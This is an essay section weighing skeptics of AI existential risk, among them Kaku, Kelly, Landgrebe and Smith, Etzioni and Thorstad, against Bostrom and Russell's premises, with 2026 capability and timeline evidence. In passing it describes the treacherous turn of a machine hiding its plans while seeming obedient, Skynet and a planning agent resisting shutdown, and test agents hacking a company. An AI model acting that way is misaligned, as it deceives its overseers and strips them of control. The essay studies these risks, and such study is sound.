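Neither a runaway drone nor a robot with the mind of a monkey is an existential risk. Monkeys make plans and ignore instructions, but they have never come close to overpowering humanity. Bostrom and Russell worry about a machine that surpasses people in intelligence as people surpass gorillas, so the danger they describe begins well above the monkey level, where Kaku stopped.

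The argument is reassuring mainly because of step 3. A ladder of animals makes progress easy to follow, because anyone can tell a mouse from a dog. It also assumes that machines will acquire abilities in the order they appear on the ladder. If Russell is right that intelligence has no single scale, a machine may not fit anywhere on it. Bostrom's treacherous turn raises a different problem, because a machine that hides its plans would look obedient at every level.

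Besides time, step 4 requires a chip that can recognize a murderous thought, and the machines in Bostrom's examples don't have any. The paperclip maker thinks about wire and raw materials, and the machine with the electrodes thinks about how to make its sponsor happy. The chip would have to work out that these thoughts lead to disaster, which may be as hard as the problem it was meant to solve. This difficulty arises whether or not a clever machine would let the switch work.

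### Is Kaku a skeptic?

Kaku accepts more of the case made by Bostrom and Russell than his relaxed tone suggests.

| Premise | Kaku's position |
|---|---|
| 1. Machines can surpass people | Accepts it, but expects it only around 2100 |
| 2. The step could be quick | Denies it in effect, since machines climb one animal at a time |
| 3. Ability does not bring good goals | Accepts that a machine's goals may clash with human ones; doubts that good goals are so hard to build in |
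| 4. Most goals favor survival and resources | Does not rely on it or argue against it |
| 5. People could not reliably stop it | Denied it in 2010; by 2018 granted that it may come true one day |
| 6. It would have the means | Accepts it for the end of the century, when machines might "even replace humans" |

Kaku doubts that existential risk from AI is urgent, but he doesn't reject the risk itself, and nothing he has said commits him to giving it a very low probability. He told Creighton that armed superintelligent robots were a hundred years away, "so I'm not worried", and that people who talk about them overlook the real danger of military drones.

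That makes his position unusually sensitive to dates. Pinker thinks an intelligent machine has no reason to want power, and if he is right, it makes no difference whether the machine arrives in 2030 or 2130. Kaku, however, concedes that machines with plans of their own could be dangerous, so if they arrive early, his own reasoning gives cause for alarm. Even if he is right about the date, a child born in 2026 would be 74 in 2100, so Russell's story of the aliens who announce their arrival decades ahead still applies to Kaku's position.

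### Self-awareness as the turning point

In *The Future of Humanity* (2018), Kaku moved the threshold of danger to the point when robots become self-aware. *Today robots possess the intelligence of a beetle*, an excerpt from the book, begins with a public quarrel in 2017 between Mark Zuckerberg, who expected AI to make society richer, and Elon Musk, who feared that it could threaten humanity's existence. Kaku thinks Zuckerberg is right in the short term and Musk in the long term. Today's robots don't know that they are robots, and programmers choose their goals. A self-aware robot might set its own goals and notice that they conflict with human ones. Kaku says nobody knows when robots will become self-aware, but he thinks it may be by the end of the century. He wants people to settle the question before colonists on Mars depend on robots for their lives.

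He also offers a way to measure how conscious machines are. According to his "space-time theory of consciousness", a thing is conscious to the extent that it uses feedback loops to build a model of itself to reach some goal. A thermostat has one loop, for temperature. A flower might have ten, for things such as water, sunlight and the direction of gravity. Both are at level zero. Reptiles and insects are at level one because they model their own position in space, and social animals are at level two because they also model their place in a group. People rank above them all because they also model time, constantly imagining the future and planning for it, whereas a dog cannot understand the idea of tomorrow.

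In this theory, self-awareness is the ability to place oneself in a model of the future that fits one's goals. Kaku put the best machines of the day at the bottom of the first level. He knew that DeepMind's Go program could look ahead, but only within the game, and it stopped if asked to do something else.

The number of feedback loops is a poor measure of danger. An oil refinery has thousands, far more than a flower, yet nobody expects it to turn against its owners. Kaku can reply that the type of loop matters more than the number, and that a refinery remains at level zero however many it has. But then the count adds very little, and the assessment of danger depends on the last type, the ability to model the future.

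Bostrom and Russell consider self-awareness the wrong thing to watch for. Intelligence in Bostrom's narrow sense requires no inner experience. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines someone who inspects a program and finds that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. Learning that the program will also be conscious would not change that prediction. Yoshua Bengio, who fears AI agents when nobody can check their every step, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that he would avoid the word "consciousness" because of its associations, such as moral value.

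One of Kaku's own illustrations supports them. He retells the plot of *The Terminator*, in which the military builds a computer network, Skynet, to remove the threat of nuclear war. Skynet becomes conscious, the frightened military tries to switch it off, and it sets out to exterminate humanity because this is sure to remove the threat. The story would still make sense if Skynet never became conscious, because it would have a badly specified goal, as in premise 3, and couldn't achieve that goal once switched off, as in premise 4.

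Kaku's test looks better if his definition is applied strictly. An agent that foresees its own shutdown, and works out that its task would then remain undone, has placed itself in a model of the future that fits its goal. Premise 4 relies on this ability, which has nothing to do with feelings. To that extent, he and his critics disagree only about terminology. His next claim, that self-awareness would lead a machine to choose new goals, is the weak one. A robot could know what it is, imagine its own future in detail, and still pursue only the goal its makers gave it, such as making paperclips.

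### Tape recorders and a double-edged sword

Kaku sounded more dismissive after the arrival of ChatGPT. In a CNN interview in August 2023 he called chatbots "glorified tape recorders". *Top physicist says chatbots are just 'glorified tape recorders'* (Hetzner, 2023) reports that he said a chatbot takes snippets of what people have put on the web, splices them together and passes the result off as its own. He also said it can't tell true from false, so a human has to. Observer's *A.I. Today Is a 'Glorified Tape Recorder,' Says Theoretical Physicist Michio Kaku* (2023) presents him as part of a growing opposition to alarm about AI, alongside LeCun, who had called the fear of a takeover "preposterously ridiculous" that June.

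The comparison with a tape recorder is an objection to premise 1, or at least to the idea that chatbots are a step toward it, because a recording can't surpass the people who made it. But the comparison wrongly implies that such systems never produce anything new. AI systems have since proved theorems that every human mathematician who tried had failed to prove. A computer can also check each line of those proofs, which considerably weakens his point about truth and falsehood.

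In the same interview Kaku said that the real revolution would be quantum computing, the subject of a book he had just published. In his account, people first counted with sticks and stones, then built machines that work with zeros and ones, and are now beginning to compute with the behavior of electrons, as nature does. To find a mouse's way through a maze, he said, an ordinary computer tries the possible routes one after another, while a quantum computer analyzes them all at once. This is a common simplification, because a quantum computer gives only one result when someone reads it out, and physicists know how to make the right result likely only for certain kinds of problem. AI has nevertheless advanced since 2023 on ordinary computers.

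By the end of 2025 Kaku had returned to a middle position. In December he discussed AI on Fox News, and a notice on his official website, *KAKU ON AI "DOUBLE-EDGED SWORD"* (2025), describes the technology as "equal parts threat and opportunity" and urges attention to its ethical dilemmas. The threat could mean anything from job losses to loss of control over AI. In May 2026 he gave an interview to the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. The announcement on his website, headed *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the theory of everything, life beyond Earth and quantum computing as the interview's subjects, but does not mention dangers from AI.

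Kaku's tone has varied more than his argument. He has moved the threshold from planning to self-awareness, which he thinks leads to independent planning anyway, and he has kept the date near 2100. His only concession that affects the six premises is his comment on Reddit that a fail-safe may eventually fail.

### The timetable in 2026, and where it came from

Kaku ranked machines at the level of insects in 2010, and in February 2018 he still said they had "the intelligence of a bug". By then DeepMind's program had beaten one of the best Go players in the world. Kaku was judging AI mainly by robots, which could barely walk across a room. His examples of tasks far beyond them were picking up garbage, fixing a toilet, building a house and solving a crime, and only the last depends mostly on thinking.

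Language models took another route by learning from human writing, without having to move through the physical world. They could discuss philosophy before any machine had the practical sense of a mouse. In July 2026, OpenAI test agents hacked another company, an attack no monkey could have planned. Kaku's timetable would have put machines near the bottom of his ladder of animal intelligence at that point, more than seventy years from forming "their own strategies, their own goals".

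That phrase, from the Big Think interview, combines two things that Bostrom separates, instrumental goals and final goals. The agents of 2026 form their own strategies, which are instrumental goals, but it is much less clear whether any of them has a final goal that its makers didn't give it. A defender of Kaku could therefore say that the dangerous stage hasn't arrived. But the defender would have to give up Kaku's view that progress will be gradual and that everyone can follow it, because the two abilities he expected to appear together did not, and the first came about three-quarters of a century early.

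His method helps to explain the mistake. He interviewed more than 300 scientists for the book, and Air University's *Physics of the Future*, a favorable review, commends him for making sure that the developments he describes are consistent with the known laws of physics. The law professor Glenn Reynolds also liked the book, and Foresight Institute's *Physicist and television host sees future for nanotechnology and AI* quotes him summarizing its core message as "Embrace the machine." The physicist Neil Gershenfeld (2011) was less impressed. In his review, also titled *Physics of the Future*, he grants that the premise is appealing, since the laws of physics will probably be the same in 2100, but he complains of "a kind of future by committee", full of staples from science fiction. He thought Kaku could have got the same result with less effort by collecting the covers of popular science magazines.

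Gershenfeld complains about a lack of originality, but a committee of 300 experts can be unoriginal and still be right. The problem with Kaku's AI forecast was that the laws of physics put very few limits on the date. They allow a machine as intelligent as a person, as the brain shows, but they can't be used to predict which line of research will produce one or when. For that Kaku had to rely on what his experts thought was promising around 2010, when most of the field had little interest in large neural networks. In 2012, the year after the book came out, one of these networks won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the systems that upset his timetable descend from that work. In his introduction, part of which appears in VPM's *Excerpt* (2011), Kaku praises Jules Verne for an 1863 novel about life in the twentieth century and warns that it is very dangerous to bet against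 the future.

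## Whether machines can surpass people, and when

Kaku accepts premise 1 but doesn't expect machines to surpass people until about 2100. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks the premise has no clear meaning, and a few philosophers and cognitive scientists believe they can prove it false.

### Is anything "smarter than humans"?

Kelly made his case in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium. He faults Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a line from a small animal to a genius. Kelly argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla along such a line, because nobody has a single measure that covers them all. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. Kelly thinks every mind is a similar mix of strong and weak abilities. He concludes that "smarter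 than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions.

He accepts that machines can beat people at particular tasks, as calculators already do, and expects many more such machines, including some that think in ways not found in nature. But he insists that "no one entity will do all we do better". He argues that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to a specialist in each specialty. After 200 years of industry, machines can outrun and outlift anybody, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

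In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell responds to Kelly with the example of chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people would not be smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless. That would not make chimpanzees any safer, since they survive only because people let them.

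A creature can dominate another without leading in every dimension, so Kelly's point comes down to which dimensions matter. A squirrel's memory for acorns gives it no power over anyone. A machine that led only in chess and protein chemistry would not have the kind of power over people that people have over chimpanzees, but one that led in persuasion, hacking and long-range planning might, even if it couldn't tie a shoelace. Kelly's own comparison with industrial machinery works against him here, since a tank is dangerous to people even though it can't climb a tree.

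The rule about trade-offs holds when resources are fixed. With more computing power and better training methods, a system can improve at many things at once, as successive language models have done in programming, translation and mathematics. Specialized systems can also work together. Kelly himself expects engineers to combine different modes of thought into systems that solve problems people can't.

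Kelly also argues that intelligence must have a limit, as speed does, and asks why people couldn't already be at it. Premise 1 only requires the limit to be somewhere above the human level. The fastest cheetah is nowhere near the limit on speed. Nobody has measured how far human intelligence is from its own limit, but it would be an odd coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the maximum, especially since the need to fit through the birth canal constrains the size of the brain.

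His remaining argument is that only something very like living tissue could think in a human way at human speed, so minds that run on silicon will be alien. They may well be, but an alien mind can still be very capable.

### Attempts to prove it impossible

Russell was startled to find AI researchers themselves writing, in a report on life in 2030, that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He compared them to cancer biologists who announce that they have always known there would never be a cure, and he complained that the report gave no argument. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, do give one. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In simplified form, their argument runs:

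1. Artificial general intelligence requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, one needs a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
4. No one can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

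Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible because the mathematics for predicting complex systems doesn't exist and, they hold, never will. By complex systems they mean ones like the weather and the stock market, which are open to their surroundings, have parts and rules that change over time, and can turn tiny differences at the start into large ones later. They accept that such systems obey the laws of physics, but they put AGI in the same class as a perpetual motion machine. They don't think engineers will ever build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow.

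In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) argues that the word "emulate" is ambiguous. He points out that nobody can model a particular hurricane at sea well enough to predict to the minute when it will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Copying one person's brain is like the first task, and building a new system with human-level intelligence is like the second. Steps 3 to 5 may be a problem for people who hope to upload themselves to a computer, but building AGI doesn't require copying anyone's brain.

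Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people cope with complex surroundings and that a machine without adequate models could not. Simon wonders how well people cope with hurricanes and market crashes. Their best tools for hurricanes are flawed computer models. If flawed models are good enough for coping, machines can have them too, and if they aren't, people don't cope either.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows only that artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, which is a much weaker result than logical impossibility. They foresaw this objection and answer that the missing mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that nobody has proposed a way to develop it.

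Step 2 looks weaker than any of this. Kelly, himself a skeptic about superhuman AI, gives the counterexample of flight, which engineers achieved with propellers and fixed wings, a method unknown in nature. Landgrebe and Smith say they considered the alternatives to emulation and rejected them. But language models have since learned to converse from large amounts of text, without a predictive model of anybody's brain. The book has a chapter on why machines will not master human language, and in an endorsement the philosopher Ernie Lepore says that every dialogue is different, so "the old patterns never work." Yet patterns learned from existing text have worked rather well for language models. The abstract of the second edition, on PhilPeople, nonetheless describes the core argument as unchanged.

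Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more modest claim, with a more formal argument, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine with a human-like mind is possible in principle, but argue that nobody can produce one in practice by training it on data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in every kind of situation and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Ingenia's task is to find a program *A* of limited size that behaves at least slightly like a person:

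Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *A*(*s*) is what the program does in situation *s*, *B*ₛ is the set of things a person might do in that situation, and *B* is the set of all possible behaviors. ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as the situations get more complex, though not too fast. If people might do any of 5 things out of 100, random choice looks human 5 percent of the time, and Ingenia only has to do slightly better than that.

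They argue that even this is intractable, meaning that the time and data required become astronomical as situations grow more complex. The proof relies on a puzzle about a stream of yes-or-no data. Either a short program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to decide which. An earlier theorem shows that this task is intractable. If Ingenia had an efficient method, anyone could run it on the puzzle's data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. Whether the program beat a coin toss would show whether the data were predictable. The method would then solve a puzzle that no efficient method can solve, so it cannot exist.

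In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that the mistake lies in the data. The puzzle allows data from almost any source, including cryptographic functions that scramble their input beyond recovery. Human behavior is far more orderly. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. So the theorem rules out a method that could learn from every possible source, and Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists already knew this was impossible. Applied to other tasks, he argues, the same proof would show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which a neural network did in 2012.

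A repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like". It would also have to account for inductive biases, a learning program's built-in tendencies to favor some patterns over others, because the right biases can make an otherwise hopeless search manageable. Guerzhoy says that nobody has proved that training can or can't produce AGI.

Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI systems to impress people anyway. They call these systems decoys and predict that rigorous tests will keep exposing how little the systems resemble people. They may be right about the resemblance, but Premise 1 is about ability, and chess programs beat grandmasters without playing much like them.

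### Overpopulation on Mars

Other skeptics accept that machines could surpass people but question whether the issue is urgent. Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to support the same view with data.

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers in the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies.

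| Expected arrival | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0 | 0% |
| After 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| Later than that | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as too far off to foresee. He concluded that few of the people who should know consider AI a threat to humanity.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had never asked his respondents about a threat. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machines would be bad or extremely bad for humanity on balance. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni had counted one of the most worried people in the field as unworried. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's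 figures would also support the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

They are right that predicting when superintelligence will arrive is different from judging whether it is dangerous. Their alternative headline also overstates the survey's findings, because someone who expected superintelligence in 500 years would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 30. Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and wrote that "time will tell". The first ten years ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence, as all 80 respondents had expected.

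Russell replies to Ng that the distance of a danger means little until one compares it with the time needed to prepare. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say how long a defense would take. If it took 30 years, the last safe date to begin would be 2039. Russell also thinks Ng's Mars analogy is wrong, because companies and governments are putting enormous resources into more capable AI, while nobody is shipping billions of people to Mars. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

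The asteroid example slightly favors the case for early work, because an asteroid's path follows known mechanics and engineers would know decades ahead what they had to deflect. AI researchers in 2016 did not know what kind of system they would have to make safe, and Russell himself expected a return to logic and probability that never came. Ng could fairly have said that much of the early work would be wasted, though that defense gets weaker as such machines start to appear.

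### What machines could do in late 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The conjecture is one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues,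 2025) had reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040.

This result is compatible with Landgrebe and Smith's view. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) quotes Smith as granting that algorithms can outperform people in "completely rule-determined confined settings", and mathematics is a good candidate for such a setting. But the rules of logic only determine whether a finished proof is valid, and in 167 years mathematicians had not derived from them a method for finding this one.

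Long software tasks are closer to ordinary paid work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives a model's probability of success for each task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself needs.

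Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Kelly wrote in 2017 that AIs were not getting twice as smart even every ten years and that he could find no evidence of exponential gains anywhere, but those claims no longer hold.

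The measurements are rough, though. Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval for one earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Multiplying task length by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Because difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range, the flat stretch exaggerates past progress more than recent gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) end the title of METR's own November update by saying that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

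Skeptics have stronger support in the tasks that models still do badly. For that update METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but this is much harder where success is vague or takes years to show. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), published in October by the research group Epoch AI, reported a similar weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of its gain, respectively. Two newer models did better, but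 they already knew of the method.

AI lags much further behind on physical and visual tasks. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the benchmarks mislead even about office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses internal OpenAI and Google records to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. Benchmarks tend to leave out messy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up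 its own development?*.

GPT-6.2 Astra provides evidence for both camps. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that it surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agrees that it solves extremely hard problems but complains that it has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is the kind of lopsided bundle of abilities Kelly describes, but it is less reassuring than he made it sound, because such a bundle now does some research mathematics and a good deal of programming better than people.

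### Forecasts of when

The most careful recent survey of AI timelines is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which polled a panel in April and May. It sets a strict milestone. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

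The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80 percent. Assuming it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, also said 80 percent, and their median date was 2047.

The word "assuming" lowers the odds. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so the experts' figures imply a chance of roughly 40 percent by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039. But a system could miss the milestone because there is one occupation it cannot do, and still be far ahead of people in the abilities that bring power. Machines could therefore become dangerous before they reach the milestone, and a one-in-five chance within 13 years is already too high for the comparison with Mars to hold.

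The panel also made short-range forecasts. When the survey opened on April 20, the best horizon at 80 percent reliability was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Landgrebe and Smith give no date, and Kaku has not changed his. The superforecasters are the closest example of doubters who have changed their minds. In 2025 they expected AI to matter less by 2040 than the experts did, and their most common rating was "technology of the decade", comparable to credit cards. Nine months later their most common rating was "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, and their average rating had risen about twice as much as the experts'. However, this change concerned AI's importance, and the panel had no earlier AGI date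 to compare.

People who expect AGI soon have revised their forecasts in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) then shortened its forecast slightly more. Forecasters who study this question full time and still reverse themselves within a year are probably reacting largely to the latest models, and any date they give could be wrong by many years.

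## Whether machines could improve themselves very fast

Forecasts of when machines will match people do not cover what happens after that. Premise 2 is that machines could go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The main reason for believing this is still the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* begins by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Since such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines, he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

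Good's conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 10 points more, the next one 5 more, then 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120. Good needed a further assumption about how large the improvements are and how long each one takes.

Bostrom's version has a place for that assumption:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

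Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter through that effort. *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to this chapter of Bostrom's book, lists his three speeds: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thinks a moderate or fast takeoff is likely, because a machine that does most of the work of improving itself adds to the optimization power each time it improves.

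The guide *Superintelligence 6* finds Bostrom's case for the faster speeds weak. Bostrom hoped that progress would be easy at first because a new machine could draw on spare hardware and on human writing it had not yet read, but a machine can make each of these gains only once. The guide concludes that without them, the argument depends on an enormous increase in effort.

### The growth model

A simple model makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *I* be a machine's ability and suppose that it grows at the rate

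d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*ᵇ

where *k* sets the general pace and *b* measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. In Bostrom's terms, if effort grows in step with ability and difficulty grows as *I*ᶜ, then *b* = 1 − *c*. Constant difficulty gives *b* = 1. To get above 1, either further gains must become easier as the machine improves, or effort must grow faster than ability.

Suppose that ability doubles in the first 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2¹⁻ᵇ times as long as the one before.

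| *b* | Months for each of the first four doublings | Ability after ten years, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | No answer: the curve goes to infinity after two years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1,024 times |
| ½ | 12, 17, 24, 34 | About 26 times |

With *b* = 2, a machine that is twice as able improves four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last and any number of them fits into 24 months. This is the runaway case, though the model must break down at some point because nothing real becomes infinite. With *b* = 1, a machine that is twice as able improves twice as fast, which gives steady exponential growth. With *b* = ½, it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, so it keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last.

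The threshold *b* = 1 doesn't quite separate danger from safety, though people tend to treat it that way. If *b* is 1.1 and the first doubling takes a year, the runaway takes about 15 years to arrive. But hardly anyone would have time to react if ability doubled every week, even with *b* at exactly 1, where there is no runaway in the mathematical sense. The value of *b* also depends on the scale for *I*, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Bostrom knew that such equations are crude and, as MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out, offered them only as illustrations. In one of his examples, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, and he adds that its assumption of constant difficulty would fail near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

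### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and limits

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks *b* is probably low, though he doesn't use this notation. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the idea of machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported.

One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

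The same figures can also support premise 2, though they seem to weaken it badly. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research group Forethought, uses a number called *r*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, says it is usually estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (getting the same ability out of less computing) by the growth rate of the inputs to research. Once machines do the research on a fixed stock of hardware, *r* above 1 gives an explosion and *r* below 1 gives what he calls a fizzle. The same division for chips gives an *r* of roughly 5, because density grew by about 35 percent a year and research effort by about 7 percent. Ideas did get harder to find, but each doubling of research effort still produced about five doublings of density.

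Better chips didn't lead to explosive progress in chip design, because doubling the transistors on a chip is not equivalent to doubling the number of engineers. Premise 2 requires that better AI lead to more or better research. Thorstad doubts that the gains in research would be proportional. He points out that computing power has grown exponentially while performance at tasks such as chess has improved at a much more even pace. This comparison again depends on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so when a rating rises steadily, the odds grow exponentially.

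Estimates of *r* for AI itself have a known bias. Some improvements help large training runs far more than small ones, and in the past companies were enlarging their runs at the same time. In Davidson's invented example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 size of 10²⁵ operations, the new methods might only match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a factor of 2.5. Hardware would hardly grow during an explosion, so 2.5 is the right figure to use. Davidson guesses that the correction is small, and he asks the companies to publish the data needed to check this.

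Thorstad next objects that whatever is hardest to speed up may limit progress. If machines did 90 percent of the work of AI research instantly, and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go at most ten times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since engineering is one part of the labor and labor is one input among several. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI also expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power to become scarcer as other bottlenecks ease.

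Proponents of an intelligence explosion can reply that the share will rise above 90 percent, and that at 99 percent the limit is a hundredfold speedup. This is a fair answer for tasks that wait on people, but it's poor for those that wait on machines, because a month-long training run takes just as long when an AI orders it. Companies can choose their runs better or make them smaller, but they can't build a data center in a week.

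Thorstad also appeals to physical limits on chips, as Kaku did. These limits, like the limit on intelligence that Kelly expects, would refute the premise only if they were close to the human level. Thorstad's evidence that they are close concerns hardware more than software.

### Brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made a different objection in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He thinks intelligence depends on the body and its surroundings as well as the brain. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably be of little use, and children who grow up without human contact never acquire most human abilities. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things. Most of what anyone can do comes from language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them.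 Chollet also argues that civilization, rather than any single brain, would design a brain's successor, and that civilization constantly improves itself without an intelligence explosion. The number of people working in science has grown exponentially, but he estimates that scientific progress is roughly linear.

Yudkowsky answered him the same year. He argued that the brain must matter a great deal, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home still doesn't learn physics. He also thought the history of science was a poor test, because scientists' brains have stayed the same throughout. In his view, an explosion would start when the brains improved along with everything else.

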